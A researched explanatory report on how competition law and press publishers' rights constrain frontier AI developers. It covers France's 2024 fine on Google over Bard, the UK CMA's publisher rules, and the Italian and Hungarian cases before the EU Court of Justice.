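# How competition and media law constrain frontier AI developers

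## The laws involved and how they reach AI developers

Competition law restrains companies with great market power. Media law covers, among much else, who may republish the news, who pays for it and who has to carry it. Legislators wrote most of these laws before modern AI existed, or without thinking about it. Both kinds of law now bind frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. France's competition authority has fined Google partly over its use of press articles to train its chatbot Bard, and the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) has ordered Google to let publishers keep their pages out of its AI products. Related disputes have come up in Italy, Hungary, Australia and Canada. These laws interest people who think about governing AI partly because they already have regulators, fines and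 years of practice behind them, while laws written specifically for frontier models are few and new.

### Four kinds of law

Classic competition law, which Americans call antitrust, punishes after the fact. The central EU rule is Article 102 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which bans abuse of dominance, meaning conduct by a company with great market power that exploits customers or suppliers or shuts out rivals. Dominance itself is legal, so an authority has to show both that a company dominates a market and that it acted abusively, which takes a long time. For example, the European Commission fined Google €2.95 billion in September 2025 for distorting competition in advertising technology, after an investigation of several years (Loyens & Loeff, 2025). Authorities can also order interim measures, which bind a company during an investigation, but only if they show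 that the matter is urgent.

Impatience with this pace led to a newer kind of competition rule, which regulators set in advance for a few very large firms. The EU's Digital Markets Act of 2022 lists things that designated "gatekeeper" platforms must and must not do. Under the UK's Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act of 2024, the CMA first designates a firm as having strategic market status, meaning entrenched market power in a particular digital activity, and can then impose conduct requirements tailored to that firm. The law firm Kennedys' *The UK digital markets regime in action* explains that only companies with turnover above £1 billion in the UK or £25 billion worldwide qualify, and that designation implies no wrongdoing. The CMA therefore has to show that the firm is powerful and that the rule is proportionate and serves fair dealing, open choices, or trust and transparency,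 but it doesn't have to prove misconduct.

The press publishers' right, by contrast, is a property right. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/790* (2019) created it in Article 15 because news publishers were struggling to license their work to online services that made money from reusing it. It lets publishers established in the EU authorise or prohibit online use of their publications by commercial internet services. Lawyers call it a neighbouring right, meaning one akin to copyright but held by someone other than the author. The journalist's own copyright continues alongside it. The right doesn't cover hyperlinks, individual words, "very short extracts" or the facts that an article reports, and these limits matter a great deal for chatbots. Because the right comes from a directive, each member state had to write it into national law, so the French, Italian and Hungarian versions differ.

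Bargaining codes address the same complaint without creating a property right. They use the threat of arbitration or a charge to push platforms to negotiate payment with news publishers. Australia adopted the first in 2021 and Canada followed in 2023, both mainly targeting Google and Facebook. The reasoning was that publishers depended too heavily on these platforms to bargain effectively without state pressure. Codes commonly use final-offer arbitration, in which an arbitrator must choose one side's last offer in full if talks fail, so making an unreasonable offer is risky. A code can also make a platform pay for merely linking to an article, which the European right leaves free.

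Must-carry rules, which come from broadcasting, require a distributor to carry certain content. A 1992 US law, for example, makes cable companies carry local television stations, because Congress feared that the companies would otherwise drop them. Prominence rules go further and require that the content be easy to find, for example on the home screen of a smart television. The other laws address publishers' usual worry, that platforms use their news without paying for it. Must-carry rules address the worry that distributors will leave the news out. The idea comes up for AI because an assistant that answers questions about current events also chooses whose reporting people see.

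### One article, five stages

Suppose a regional newspaper in France reports that the local hospital will close its maternity ward on 1 March. Weeks later, a resident asks a chatbot where the nearest ward is, and the answer mentions the closure. Between publication and answer, the developer may have handled the article at up to five stages, and the law differs at each.

The first is **crawling**, in which a program called a crawler visits the newspaper's web page and copies the article. Copying normally needs permission, but the text and data mining exception in Article 4 of the same directive allows copying of lawfully accessible works for automated analysis unless the rightholder has opted out. For material on the open web, the opt-out should be machine-readable. The newspaper can put it in the site's metadata, and the directive's recitals also mention the site's terms and conditions.

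In **training**, the developer runs the article and an enormous number of other documents through the model, which predicts each next fragment of text. An algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the prediction slightly better each time. The finished model does not contain a file of the article, though models can sometimes reproduce passages from their training data.

Lawyers disagree about whether training an AI model reproduces protected works. Szpunar (2026), in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, concludes that it does, but that training is not an "online use" of a press publication, which would put it outside the press publishers' right. Bonadio and Guadamuz (2026), in *Preserving balance in the EU digital single market*, a study funded by Google, argue that training is not reproduction. An Advocate General advises the EU Court of Justice but does not bind it, and the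 Court has yet to rule. Oddly, Article 4 names the press publishers' right among the rights to which its exception applies, so the directive's drafters evidently thought that some data mining could fall under that right. Rijo (2026), in *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways*, reports that Szpunar considers training generally lawful under the exception unless publishers opt out.

**Fine-tuning** is a later, narrower round of training, for example on model summaries of news stories that human reviewers have corrected. If a publisher's opt-out covered only the main round, a developer could still fine-tune a model on the publisher's content. Publishers raised this concern during the CMA's consultation, and the CMA's *Interpretative Notes in relation to the Publisher Conduct Requirement* now count fine-tuning as training.

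The next stage is **grounding**, also called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). When the resident asks about maternity wards, the system searches for relevant documents, fetches the newspaper's article, and gives its text to the model with the question. The model then writes an answer from that text. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), a press release on the Szpunar opinion, describes this as collecting information from the web in real time to make answers more accurate and reliable. Without grounding, a model whose training ended in January would probably have no information about a closure that the paper announced in February. Szpunar does regard grounding as an online use of the press publication, so if the Court follows him, the European right has most force at this stage.

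Training is also harder to undo than grounding. Google told the CMA that it could not feasibly remove publishers' content that had already gone into its models, and the CMA did not insist. An opt-out from training therefore protects only future articles and future models, while one from grounding can take effect as soon as the system stops fetching the page.

The last stage is **display**, when the answer appears on the resident's screen. Nobody owns the fact that the ward closes on 1 March, but an answer that reproduces the article's paragraphs may infringe copyright. At this stage it also matters whether the answer names the newspaper and links to it, and a regulator can examine which sources come first. The CMA's *Google search fair ranking conduct requirement* (2026), for instance, extends to the AI features in Google's search results. Bargaining codes and must-carry rules also apply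 mostly at this stage, since they concern what a service shows the public. Either would be hard to apply to a developer that trained on the article but never showed any of it.

### Why Google has more exposure than a chatbot company

If the newspaper objects to OpenAI's use of its work, it can block OpenAI's crawlers and lose only whatever visitors ChatGPT would have sent.

A publisher that refused Google in the same way could go out of business. Google's main crawler, Googlebot, collects pages for ordinary search results, for AI Overviews (the AI-written summaries in search results), for the separate Gemini assistant, and for developing the models behind them. The CMA's *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026), a consultation paper from January, used data from news and press publishers and found that Google accounted for 37% of their online referrals, more than all other outside sources combined.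 Publishers could use a setting to keep their text out of AI Overviews, but it also removed the descriptive snippet from their ordinary search listings. Google's own research, from before search had AI features, had put the traffic lost by shortening listings in roughly that way at 45%.

Competition authorities commonly look for this pattern, in which a company uses power in one market to get good terms in another. The European Commission's *Commission opens investigation into possible anticompetitive conduct by Google* adds a concern about rival developers. People who upload videos to YouTube, which Google owns, have to let Google use the videos for purposes that include AI training, while YouTube's policies bar competing developers from doing the same. A company without a video platform or a search engine can't abuse its position in these ways.

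Rules based on a company's power in search can also apply to its products outside search. The Gemini assistant lies outside the activity for which the CMA designated Google, but the CMA's *Notice under section 19(1) of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act* covers Gemini's use of publishers' content because Google collected that content through its search crawler.

Google has complained that rules of this kind could place it "under heavier restrictions than its close AI rivals". The International Centre for Law and Economics similarly argued that Google would need publishers' effective consent for grounding, while other developers would be subject only to general copyright law. In its final June decision, *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026), the CMA replied that its rule addresses problems arising from Google's position in search and is separate from copyright policy. That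 is a good answer where the concern is Google's leverage over publishers, but the rule does not help a newspaper whose complaint is about ChatGPT.

Other developers also have gateways. Meta owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, and competition authorities can examine whether it favours its own AI on those services. Anthropic owns nothing comparable. Article 102 could still reach a developer without a gateway, because it applies to dominance in any market, and a chatbot that most people relied on for news could one day be dominant.

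### Four questions to ask of each law

How much any of these laws matters to a developer depends on what brings the company under the law, what duty follows, what the penalty is for breaching it, and how the company can escape.

The press publishers' right applies to any company that reproduces protected articles online, whether a start-up or Google. Competition law depends on the developer's power, which an authority must prove anew in each Article 102 case or establish beforehand by designating the developer. Bargaining codes and must-carry rules apply only to the services their statutes define, so a statute written around search engines, social networks or cable systems may not cover a chatbot.

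The press publishers' right requires a service to get permission, but it does not set a price or oblige anyone to buy, so its value depends on the publisher's ability to refuse. Todd Davies and Spencer Cohen, in their response to the CMA's consultation, argued that unequal bargaining power had undermined the right in practice. Competition authorities can address this by ordering a dominant company to negotiate fairly, offer an opt-out or hand over information. A bargaining code does something similar by statute. Must-carry rules require a service to include certain content.

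Fines under Article 102, the Digital Markets Act and the UK regime can each reach 10% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, or well over $30 billion for Google's parent company, Alphabet. Actual fines have been much smaller. A publisher who relies on the press publishers' right has to go to court for an injunction or damages, and damages depend on the loss it can prove. Under a bargaining code, a company risks an arbitrator's award or a charge, and can be fined for refusing to take part.

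A company can end a competition case by offering commitments, which are promises that the authority makes legally binding in return for closing the case. Commitments are an easy way out as long as the company keeps them, but the authority can punish a breach without proving the original abuse. The French fine was for broken commitments. A developer can avoid infringing the press publishers' right by buying a licence or using only facts, links and very short extracts. A platform facing a bargaining code can stop showing news altogether, which would hurt a social network less than a search engine.

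### Transparency and safety requirements

Some of the duties above, such as transparency requirements, could matter for AI governance more broadly. A transparency requirement is a legal duty to disclose facts about a model, its data or its operation to a regulator, a business partner or the public. For example, the CMA's rule requires Google to publish an explanation of how it uses publishers' search content to train and ground its AI services. Google may leave out commercial information whose release might significantly harm its legitimate business interests, but it must tell the CMA what it left out and why.

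A safety requirement is a legal duty aimed at preventing serious harm from a model. Article 55 of the EU's 2024 AI Act, for example, requires developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" to test them, including by trying to make them misbehave, and to assess and reduce the risks they find. The CMA's disclosure rule exists to help publishers decide whether to opt out, so a company could comply with it and still release a model that helps people build weapons.

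The two kinds of duty differ in purpose, since some safety requirements, such as reporting serious incidents, also consist of disclosure. One clause of the CMA's rule comes close to a safety requirement. It makes Google explain what steps it takes to ensure and measure the factual accuracy of its AI search features. That concerns how well the system behaves, which is closer to safety than anything about crawlers. But the clause sets no required level of accuracy, so Google could comply by honestly describing a mediocre system.

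## France: the fine over Google's use of press content to train Bard

On 15 March 2024 France's competition authority, the Autorité de la concurrence, fined Google €250 million, partly for using press articles in its chatbot Bard (since renamed Gemini) without telling the publishers. It appears to have been the first fine on an AI company connected with training data (Fortune, 2024). The legal basis was that Google had broken commitments it made in June 2022 to end a dispute about search results. The authority did not find that training on the articles was illegal.

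### A right that publishers couldn't use

France wrote the press publishers' right into national law on 24 July 2019, almost two years before the EU's deadline, as Debroux (2024) notes in *Google and the French Neighbouring Rights Saga*. The French version protects news agencies such as Agence France-Presse (AFP) as well as publishers. It also adds, in Article L. 218-4 of the Intellectual Property Code, that the payment depends on a platform's direct or indirect revenue from the content, and that the platform must give publishers the information they need to assess the payment.

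Google responded by announcing that it would stop showing extracts, photographs and videos from press sites unless the publishers let it use them for free. Most publishers agreed. The Autorité de la concurrence later noted that the free licences let Google reuse more content than it had before the law. A publisher who refused would have had a bare listing in the search results, probably next to competitors' listings with pictures, so in practice the new right brought publishers no payment.

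In November 2019 AFP, the magazine publishers' union SEPM and APIG, an alliance of general-news publishers, complained to France's competition authority, the Autorité de la concurrence. The Autorité thought that Google probably dominated general search in France. *The Autorité accepts Google's commitments to create a framework for negotiating* lists the three possible abuses it eventually identified. Refusing to negotiate or pay could amount to imposing unfair terms. Offering every publisher the same zero payment, whatever its situation, could be discrimination. Google might also have abused its power to get around the 2019 law, which let publishers grant free licences, by making non-payment the general rule. Debroux regards "circumvention of the law" as an unusual but not quite unprecedented kind of abuse.

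The press publishers' right gave publishers something to sell, and competition law addressed the problem that Google, their main customer, could refuse to pay.

### From interim measures to binding promises

On 9 April 2020, less than five months after the complaint, the Autorité ordered interim measures. Google had to negotiate in good faith with any publisher or agency that asked, finish within three months, and hand over the information that the 2019 law required. It could not let the talks affect how it ranked or displayed the publisher's articles, or its other business with the publisher. According to Debroux, the payment also had to cover the period since the law took effect, which would have given publishers roughly what a damages claim gives, without a lawsuit. The Paris Court of Appeal upheld the measures in October 2020.

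Google steered its talks with publishers towards Showcase, a new service for which they would select articles and let Google show long extracts or whole texts. It offered one overall price, with no separate figure for the uses that the publishers had asked about. It also refused to pay titles that lacked official certification as political and general news, although it estimated that it earned more direct revenue from their content than from that of certified titles. The Autorité de la concurrence, in *Remuneration of related rights for press publishers and agencies*, called this a "deliberate, elaborate and systematic strategy of non-compliance" and in July 2021 fined Google €500 million. It also threatened a penalty of €300,000 a day for each of the three complainants if Google didn't make them a proper offer within two months.

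Google then proposed commitments, and on 21 June 2022, after several revisions, the Autorité accepted them for five years, renewable once. It closed the main case without deciding whether Google had abused its dominance. Two of the seven commitments later mattered for Bard. In Commitment 1, Google promised to negotiate payment for displaying protected content on "transparent, objective and non-discriminatory criteria". In Commitment 6, it promised that the negotiations would not affect its other economic relationships with publishers. Google also had to make an offer within three months, and a publisher who disliked the offer could go to arbitration at Google's expense. The offer could be zero, however, so the commitments did not guarantee publishers any particular sum.

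In October 2022 the Autorité de la concurrence approved the advisory firm Accuracy as Google's monitoring trustee, an independent firm that checks on the Autorité's behalf whether a company is keeping its promises (*Droits Voisins*, 2022). Accuracy could see Google revenue data that was too sensitive to show to publishers. Google had to follow Accuracy's opinions on, for example, whether a publisher's request for more data was reasonable, but publishers could disagree and pursue their claims elsewhere.

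The Autorité de la concurrence's *Decision 24-D-03 of 15 March 2024* (2024) describes a poor relationship between Google and Accuracy, the trustee monitoring Google's commitments. Google paid Accuracy's invoices 43 days late on average, although the contract required payment on receipt, and pressed Accuracy to share any doubts about compliance with Google before telling the Autorité. Accuracy could not check the promises about ranking and display until April 2023, or Commitment 6 until that October, because Google had not supplied the evidence. The Autorité held that a company breaches a commitment if what it did or didn't provide prevents the trustee from verifying it. This demanding rule puts the burden of proof on the company.

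Most of the 2024 decision concerns what Google offered to pay publishers. To work out its offers, Google took the advertising revenue from a sample of search pages and divided each page's revenue equally among its results. If a page earned €1 and three of its ten results came from press sites, €0.30 counted as press revenue. Publishers were to get a percentage of the total, which Google split among them using outside estimates of their traffic. The Autorité keeps that percentage confidential. Google excluded results that showed only a headline, although they made up roughly 20–30% of what Google News displayed in September 2022. It added a lump sum for the indirect benefit it gets when people use Google more because it has news. This sum was worth less than 1% of its French search advertising revenue, although the Paris Court of Appeal had indicated that the indirect benefit was the larger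 part. Publishers could not reconstruct these calculations from the notes Google sent them.

### What the Autorité found about Bard

Google launched Bard in France on 13 July 2023, and a week later the Autorité opened an investigation, on its own initiative, into whether Google was keeping its promises. When investigators asked how the chatbot worked, Google acknowledged that some of the training data for PaLM, its language model at the time, came from the sites of publishers and news agencies. They also asked whether this content was French or foreign, but Google didn't say. Bard used Google Search to ground its answers. A filter was supposed to remove any draft containing recognisable press text before it was displayed, but APIG had screenshots of Bard giving users news headlines and summaries.

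Konbini, an online news company, told investigators that nobody had discussed Bard with it. APIG was convinced that Google had trained on its members' articles but could only infer this from Bard's answers. The Autorité concluded that Google had used press content in training, grounding and display without telling publishers. It also found that Google was already collecting the training data during the talks over the 2022 commitments and had not told the Autorité either. This breached the transparency obligation in Commitment 1.

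Commitment 1, a promise about negotiating criteria, does not obviously cover Google's use of press content for Bard. It concerned payment for displaying content, and by default the talks excluded any service that did not exist when a publisher asked to negotiate. A publisher could ask to add a new service, with a separate payment for it. But MediaLaws' *Google vs. Publishers*, a commentary by three lawyers, notes that publishers could only do this if they knew about every service on which Google used their content. This seems the best argument for the Autorité's view that the commitment applied. The Autorité's own reasoning was shorter, saying that Google had deprived publishers of the chance to know whether and when it was using their data to train and then run a new service.

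The breach of Commitment 6 concerned publishers' inability to opt out of Bard alone. EU law already let them opt out of text and data mining, but APIG said that AI tools seemed to ignore its members' opt-outs. Humanoid, another publisher, knew of no technical instruction that would let Google list a page in its search results but keep it out of Bard. The only reliable method was to block Google's crawler, which would also have removed the publisher from Search, Google News and Discover, Google's feed of suggested articles. These were the services for which publishers were negotiating payment. The Autorité found that by tying Bard to them, Google had broken its promise to keep the negotiations separate. Accuracy had judged Google's compliance with Commitment 6 satisfactory in its October 2023 report, but the Autorité, which does not have to follow its trustee, reached the opposite conclusion.

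On 28 September 2023, Google launched Google-Extended, which gave site owners the control they had lacked. They opt out by naming it in robots.txt, the file that tells crawlers which pages they may visit. Google's crawler still collects the pages for Search, but Google told investigators that it would not use them to train or ground Bard. Like the UK opt-out, the setting does not affect models already trained on a site's content.

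Investigators tested the opt-out on 10 October 2023. The broadcaster TF1 had set the Google-Extended tag on its two sites, but Bard still gave a detailed answer about TF1's main news of the day and attributed the information to those sites. The Autorité took this to suggest that Bard was still using them for grounding, and called the opt-out's effectiveness "unsatisfactory". One query is weak evidence, particularly since chatbots often misidentify their sources. But a publisher would have had no better way to check, which is a problem for any opt-out that the developer designs and runs itself. MediaLaws suggests that requiring permission before training might be better.

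### The question it left open

The Autorité de la concurrence did not decide whether using press articles in an AI service falls under the press publishers' right. It wrote in *Related rights*, its press release on the fine, that the question "has not yet been settled". In the decision, it stated that its finding on transparency did not prejudge whether Bard used protected content. It could leave the matter open because Google had promised more than the right itself required.

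If the right covers grounding, Google has to negotiate with publishers over payment for it, as it does for search extracts. If it doesn't, the French decision entitles publishers only to know about the use and to refuse it without leaving Search. The decision did not require Google to pay them for Bard.

Both sides nonetheless claimed a win. According to Fortune, Google said that the Autorité had not challenged the way it used web content for generative AI, and that the EU's text and data mining exception already dealt with the issue. Pascal Rogard, head of SACD, a French society that manages authors' rights, said the decision confirmed press publishers' right to authorise or prohibit AI uses, according to Electron Libre's *AI*. Rogard's reading is wrong, since the Autorité expressly avoided that point. Google's is accurate but incomplete, because the exception protects a developer only when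 the rightholder hasn't opted out, and the publishers complained that they couldn't opt out without vanishing from Search. Szpunar's later opinion, which would put grounding under the press publishers' right and training outside it, suggests that each side may be partly correct.

### How far the decision works as a precedent

Google settled without admitting guilt. Under the French settlement procedure, a company that gives up the chance to contest the charges is told a range for the fine in advance, and the Autorité picks a figure within it. Because Google didn't dispute the practices, the Autorité only described them. Its reasoning on Bard takes up only a couple of pages, which leaves later authorities and courts little reasoning to draw on.

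MediaLaws calls the argument "strained", because Bard reached France a year after Google made its commitments. One reply is that Google was already collecting the training data while it negotiated the commitments, even if it hadn't yet launched the product. Another is that French courts consider a commitment's purpose as well as its wording, and the purpose here was to stop Google from using its superior information against publishers. The Autorité usually reads commitments strictly, however, and the start date it gave for the breach is hard to explain. It held that Google had been breaching Commitment 6 since 27 July 2022, when the commitments took effect, and the only reason it gave was Bard. That date makes sense only if Google already had to give publishers a way to refuse the collection of training data, long before Bard launched.

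Debroux, who advises clients on matters involving Google, welcomes the flexibility but worries about its effect on legal certainty. He regards the approach as specific to Google's commitments on neighbouring rights and doubts that it could be used elsewhere. The two fines total €750 million, but neither was for abuse of dominance. The Autorité imposed the first because Google disobeyed an order and the second because it broke its commitments. OpenAI or Anthropic, which had made no such commitments, could have trained on the same French articles without disclosing it and not risked this particular fine. Publishers seeking damages from Google also lack a formal finding of abuse, although Debroux thinks they could still succeed because the Autorité carefully described the harm to competition.

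The legal theory behind the fine probably matters more than its size. Google paid less than 1% of the legal maximum of €26.86 billion. The Autorité set a single sum for all the breaches, so there is no way to tell how much was for Bard.

### What has happened since

As part of the settlement, Google offered to correct several of the practices. It would drop the €100 threshold below which it had paid publishers nothing, and value the indirect benefit of press content at no less than its direct search revenue from that content. It would also send publishers and agencies a "narrative summary" of how it uses press content to run Bard, and later Gemini, in France, with information on the tools for controlling that use. This is a real but modest transparency requirement, because the summary need not identify any articles and goes to Google's negotiating partners, not to the public. The Autorité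 took note of these measures and warned that carrying them out would not excuse Google if they failed to remedy the breaches.

When the Autorité consulted in April 2025 on the status and role of trustees in merger cases, Alphabet (2025) sent comments and asked that they apply to contentious proceedings as well.

The dispute then moved to AI Overviews. On 11 August 2026, Euronews reported in *Résumés IA* (2026) that APIG had asked the Autorité to make Google respect its 2022 commitments. A day later, Journal du Net's *Google annonce avoir modifié sa méthode de rémunération de la presse* (2026) reported that nearly 300 titles backed the complaint and that Google had announced a change in how it pays the press.

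In July 2026 the Autorité ordered Meta to resume good-faith negotiations with French publishers and agencies over content on services such as Facebook and Instagram, according to Clubic's *Droits voisins* (2026). *French media ask the competition watchdog to make Google pay* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Meta also had to draw up a payment plan, and that the publishers wanted the Autorité to require the same of Google for AI Overviews.

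It is unclear whether the 2022 commitments already cover AI Overviews. Google can less easily call them a separate new service than it could Bard, because they appear inside Search, which was always part of the negotiations. But the publishers now want payment, and a summary in a model's own words may not count as "protected content", which the commitments define as the publisher's texts, photos and videos, minus what the law exempts, such as very short extracts. The Autorité could avoid this question in 2024 because it was only enforcing disclosure and a way for publishers to opt out. It will struggle to set up a payment scheme for AI answers without deciding what Google is paying for.

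In July 2026 the Autorité also published an opinion on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks for a user. It warned that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic together controlled more than 84% of the sector, as reported in Clubic's *L'Autorité de la concurrence pointe la mainmise d'OpenAI, Anthropic et Google* (2026). The opinion is advisory, and a high combined share does not make any one of the three dominant. A French case against OpenAI or Anthropic modelled on this one would normally have to establish that company's dominance first.

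Parliament, meanwhile, gave final approval on 19 November 2026 to a bill that lets the media regulator, ARCOM, demand data from platforms, penalise them and set the payment for press content, according to Boero (2026), in *Droits voisins*. These powers address the two problems that sent publishers to the Autorité in 2019, when Google held the data and could refuse to pay. Unlike the commitments, they do not depend on a platform's promises.

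### When the first five years end

Google's commitments became binding when it received formal notice on 27 July 2022, so their first five-year term appears to end in late July 2027. The date usually given is June 2027, five years after the Autorité accepted them. The Autorité can extend the commitments once, for another five years, if it gives reasons. Those reasons would presumably include Google's record of breaches and could include the complaint about AI Overviews.

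If the Autorité lets Google's commitments lapse, publishers will keep the press publishers' right and the statutory right to information about how platforms use their work. They will lose the three-month deadline, the trustee, arbitration at Google's expense, and the commitment that the Autorité used to separate Bard from Search. Google would still have to obey Article 102, but the Autorité could no longer fine it for new conduct just because that conduct broke a commitment. It would have to show abuse, or at least enough urgency for interim measures, as it did in 2020. ARCOM could take over much of the work on data and payment, but how much it could do about AI would depend on whether the press publishers' right covers grounding and display.

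## Italy and Hungary: the press publishers' right before the EU Court of Justice

French publishers needed competition law to benefit from the press publishers' right. Italy instead wrote bargaining rules into the right itself, and Meta challenged them. That dispute led to the EU Court of Justice's first judgment on Article 15 of the 2019 directive, on 12 May 2026. A second case, between a Hungarian website owner and Google, concerns how far the right covers chatbots, a question the Autorité de la concurrence left open when it fined Google over Bard. The Court has not yet ruled in that case, but Advocate General Maciej Szpunar delivered his opinion on 3 November 2026.

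Both cases reached the Court of Justice as references for a preliminary ruling. In this procedure, a national court pauses its case, asks that court how to interpret EU law, and then decides the dispute itself in line with the answer. The answer also binds other national courts across the EU that face a similar issue.

### The Italian scheme

Article 43-bis of the Italian Copyright Act entitles publishers to "fair compensation" for online use of their articles. Services that use the articles have to negotiate, and they may not reduce a publisher's visibility in search results during the talks. They must also provide the data needed to calculate the payment, such as what they earn from the articles, within 30 days of a request. If a service withholds the data, AGCOM, Italy's communications regulator, can fine it up to 1% of its annual turnover. If the talks fail, either side can ask AGCOM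 to determine the amount.

AGCOM starts from the two sides' proposals and picks the one that meets its criteria, or sets its own figure if neither does. This is close to the final-offer arbitration in bargaining codes, except that AGCOM can reject both offers. Its criteria, adopted in January 2023, start with the advertising revenue that the service earns from a publisher's articles and subtract what the publisher earns from readers whom the service sends to its site. The publisher can receive up to 70% of the remainder. *Meta v. AGCOM* (Di Giorgi, 2026) describes AGCOM's figure as a technical benchmark for the negotiations. Either side can refuse to sign a deal at that figure and leave the matter to the courts.

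The Italian duties resemble the interim measures that the Autorité ordered in 2020, which required Google to negotiate with publishers, hand over data and leave their rankings unchanged. But the Autorité could order this only because Google probably dominated French search, and the order bound only Google. The Italian rules apply to any online service that uses press articles, and AGCOM doesn't have to show that the service has market power.

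### Why the Court allowed it

Meta asked the Lazio Regional Administrative Court to annul AGCOM's criteria. It argued that the Italian rules went beyond the directive and infringed its freedom to conduct a business under the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights.

The Court of Justice, sitting as a Grand Chamber, largely sided with Italy. It held that Article 15 fixes the content of the right for the whole EU, so member states can't redefine it (Rosati, 2026, *Italian transposition of press publishers' right may be compatible with EU law*). But because the directive doesn't lay down detailed rules for putting the right into practice, states can write their own if those rules serve the directive's aims, which include making it easier for publishers to license their work.

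The Court justified the data duty on the grounds that only the services know how much they earn, or expect to earn, from press articles, which puts publishers in a weaker position in price negotiations, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the judgment (2026). It justified the visibility duty on the grounds that a service could otherwise put pressure on publishers, as Google did in France in 2019, or hide what the articles are worth. If a search engine cut a publisher's listings to bare links during the talks, the listings would probably attract fewer clicks, and the data would then show that the articles earned very little.

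The Court accepted that these duties, together with AGCOM's power to impose penalties, limit the freedom to conduct a business. It thought the limit was probably justified, because the duties help publishers recover their investment and service providers' freedom has to be balanced against intellectual property and media pluralism. It left the final check to the Italian court.

### No payment without use

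The judgment also restricts what Italy can do. Any payment must be in return for authorisation to use the articles, and the publisher must remain free to refuse that authorisation or grant it without charge. Rosati highlights paragraph 62, in which the Court rules out replacing the power to prohibit use with a mere right to payment. A service that doesn't use press articles owes no payment, and if it doesn't intend to use them either, it doesn't have to hand over data or protect publishers' visibility.

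Commentators disagree about how good the judgment is for publishers. Di Giorgi, who works for AGCOM, calls it an important endorsement of the Italian model. Wolters Kluwer's *Rebalancing imbalances in the Digital Economy* suggests it could lead to more mechanisms of this kind. Rosati thinks people who saw a victory for the media over big technology companies may have misread it, because so much now depends on whether a service "uses" an article.

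This matters more for Meta than for Google. Google's own systems copy headlines and extracts from publishers' sites, whereas users and publishers post the articles on Facebook. Meta can therefore argue that it doesn't use them, and Rosati expects litigation about this in several countries. Szpunar addressed part of the question on 19 November, in an opinion on a similar Belgian law that subsidiaries of Google, Meta and Spotify are contesting. He thinks the right applies where a service reuses an article that the publisher has already put online, but not where publishers themselves put their articles on the service (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Advocate General Szpunar examines the compatibility with EU law of Belgian legislation*, 2026). If the Court agrees, Meta would owe newspapers nothing for what they post on their own Facebook pages, and the dispute would narrow to articles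 that other people share.

Rosati also argues that proposals to let AI developers train on protected works as long as they pay have no legal foundation, because exclusive rights can't become mere rights to payment. That seems right for a member state acting alone. It is too strong if it is meant to cover the EU's own legislature, which could amend the directive and has already combined a copyright exception with compulsory payment for private copying.

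An Italian publisher that wanted to know what a chatbot company earns from its articles would probably start with the data duty. Companies can be fined for breaching it, but it has gaps for AI. The data is meant for setting a price, and in the Belgian case Szpunar would limit any such duty to the information necessary for that and require publishers to keep it confidential. AGCOM's criteria also start from advertising revenue, which suits a search engine better than an assistant sold by subscription. The biggest gap is that the duty applies only if the company uses the articles, which is often what the publisher is trying to find out. In France, Google did not acknowledge that it had trained on press sites until the Autorité's investigators asked.

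### The Hungarian case

Like Company runs several Hungarian web portals, including balatonkornyeke.hu, which publishes free articles about Lake Balaton and earns money from advertisements. On 21 July 2023, it reported that the Hungarian singer Kozsó wanted to bring freshwater dolphins to an aquarium at the lake. Someone later asked Gemini to summarise the article in Hungarian. According to Rijo's account of Szpunar's opinion, Gemini described a pool on the Tihany peninsula, 25 metres long, 15 metres wide and 5 metres deep, that would hold 1,000 cubic metres of water, and it mentioned critics who feared for the dolphins and the environment. None of this was in the article. The figures are also inconsistent, since a pool of that size would hold 1,875 cubic metres.

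Like Company sued Google in the Budapest Regional Court. It claims that between 13 June 2023 and 31 May 2024, Google trained on its articles, reproduced them and made them available to the public through the chatbot. Like Company relies only on the press publishers' right, and it confirmed at the hearing in Luxembourg that it does not claim copyright in the articles.

According to Bonadio and colleagues, Google's defence consists of arguments that are standard in generative AI litigation but that the Court of Justice has never ruled on. Hong, who covered the hearing for Courthouse News, reports that one judge asked whether Google accepted that a model might memorise text. Google's lawyer replied that memorisation can't be completely ruled out in statistical systems, but that nothing showed the model had reproduced specific articles. The lawyer said the model builds its text from learned patterns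 and does not retrieve stored passages. That may be a fair description of a model working from its training alone. When Gemini uses grounding, however, the article's text is part of the model's input, so the model can reproduce it without having memorised it.

The Hungarian court asked four questions, which João Pedro Quintais summarises in *First Reflections on AG Szpunar's Opinion in Like Company* (Kluwer Copyright Blog, 2026). Two concern whether showing a press publication's content in a chatbot's response makes it available to the public, and whether the provider thereby reproduces it. The other two concern whether training involves reproduction and, if so, whether the text and data mining exception covers it.

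The European Commission argued that the Court should reject the whole reference as inadmissible. Szpunar disagreed, although he found the request vague about the technology and about whether Like Company counts as a press publisher. He wrote that the Hungarian court was "evidently lost in the AI landscape" and needed guidance.

### Training

Szpunar advises the Court not to answer the two training questions because they are hypothetical. There is no evidence that Google trained Gemini on Like Company's articles. Even if it had, training is not an "online use" of a press publication, so it would fall outside the only right Like Company relies on.

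If the Court adopts the second reason, no publisher in the EU could use the press publishers' right against training, however good its evidence. A publisher would have to rely on copyright in the articles, which journalists often transfer to their employers. That claim would then be subject to the text and data mining exception.

Szpunar also considers, for completeness, whether training infringes copyright. He concludes that training involves copying but the text and data mining exception generally allows it. The directive defines text and data mining as any automated technique for analysing digital text and data to generate information, including patterns and correlations. Training fits this definition fairly well, since it adjusts a model to patterns in text.

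Szpunar also found that the three-step test did not call for a narrower reading of the exception. The test limits copyright exceptions to certain special cases that don't conflict with the normal exploitation of a work or unreasonably harm the rightholder. This finding is probably the most contestable part of his view on training. *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes* (Schrepel, 2026) lists the market claims on which Szpunar's opinion rests, including that a market for training licences already exists and that free training would reduce revenue from it. Szpunar also thinks that licensing works one by one would be very costly, and that copyright doesn't protect anyone against competition as such. A defender of his view could add that rightholders who want to sell licences can opt out of the exception first.

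That opt-out and the requirement of lawful access both limit the exception. Cornelißen (2026) explains in *EuGH-Gutachten* that, in Szpunar's view, developers may not gather training data from obviously illegal sources such as pirate sites and shadow libraries (unauthorised online collections of books and papers).

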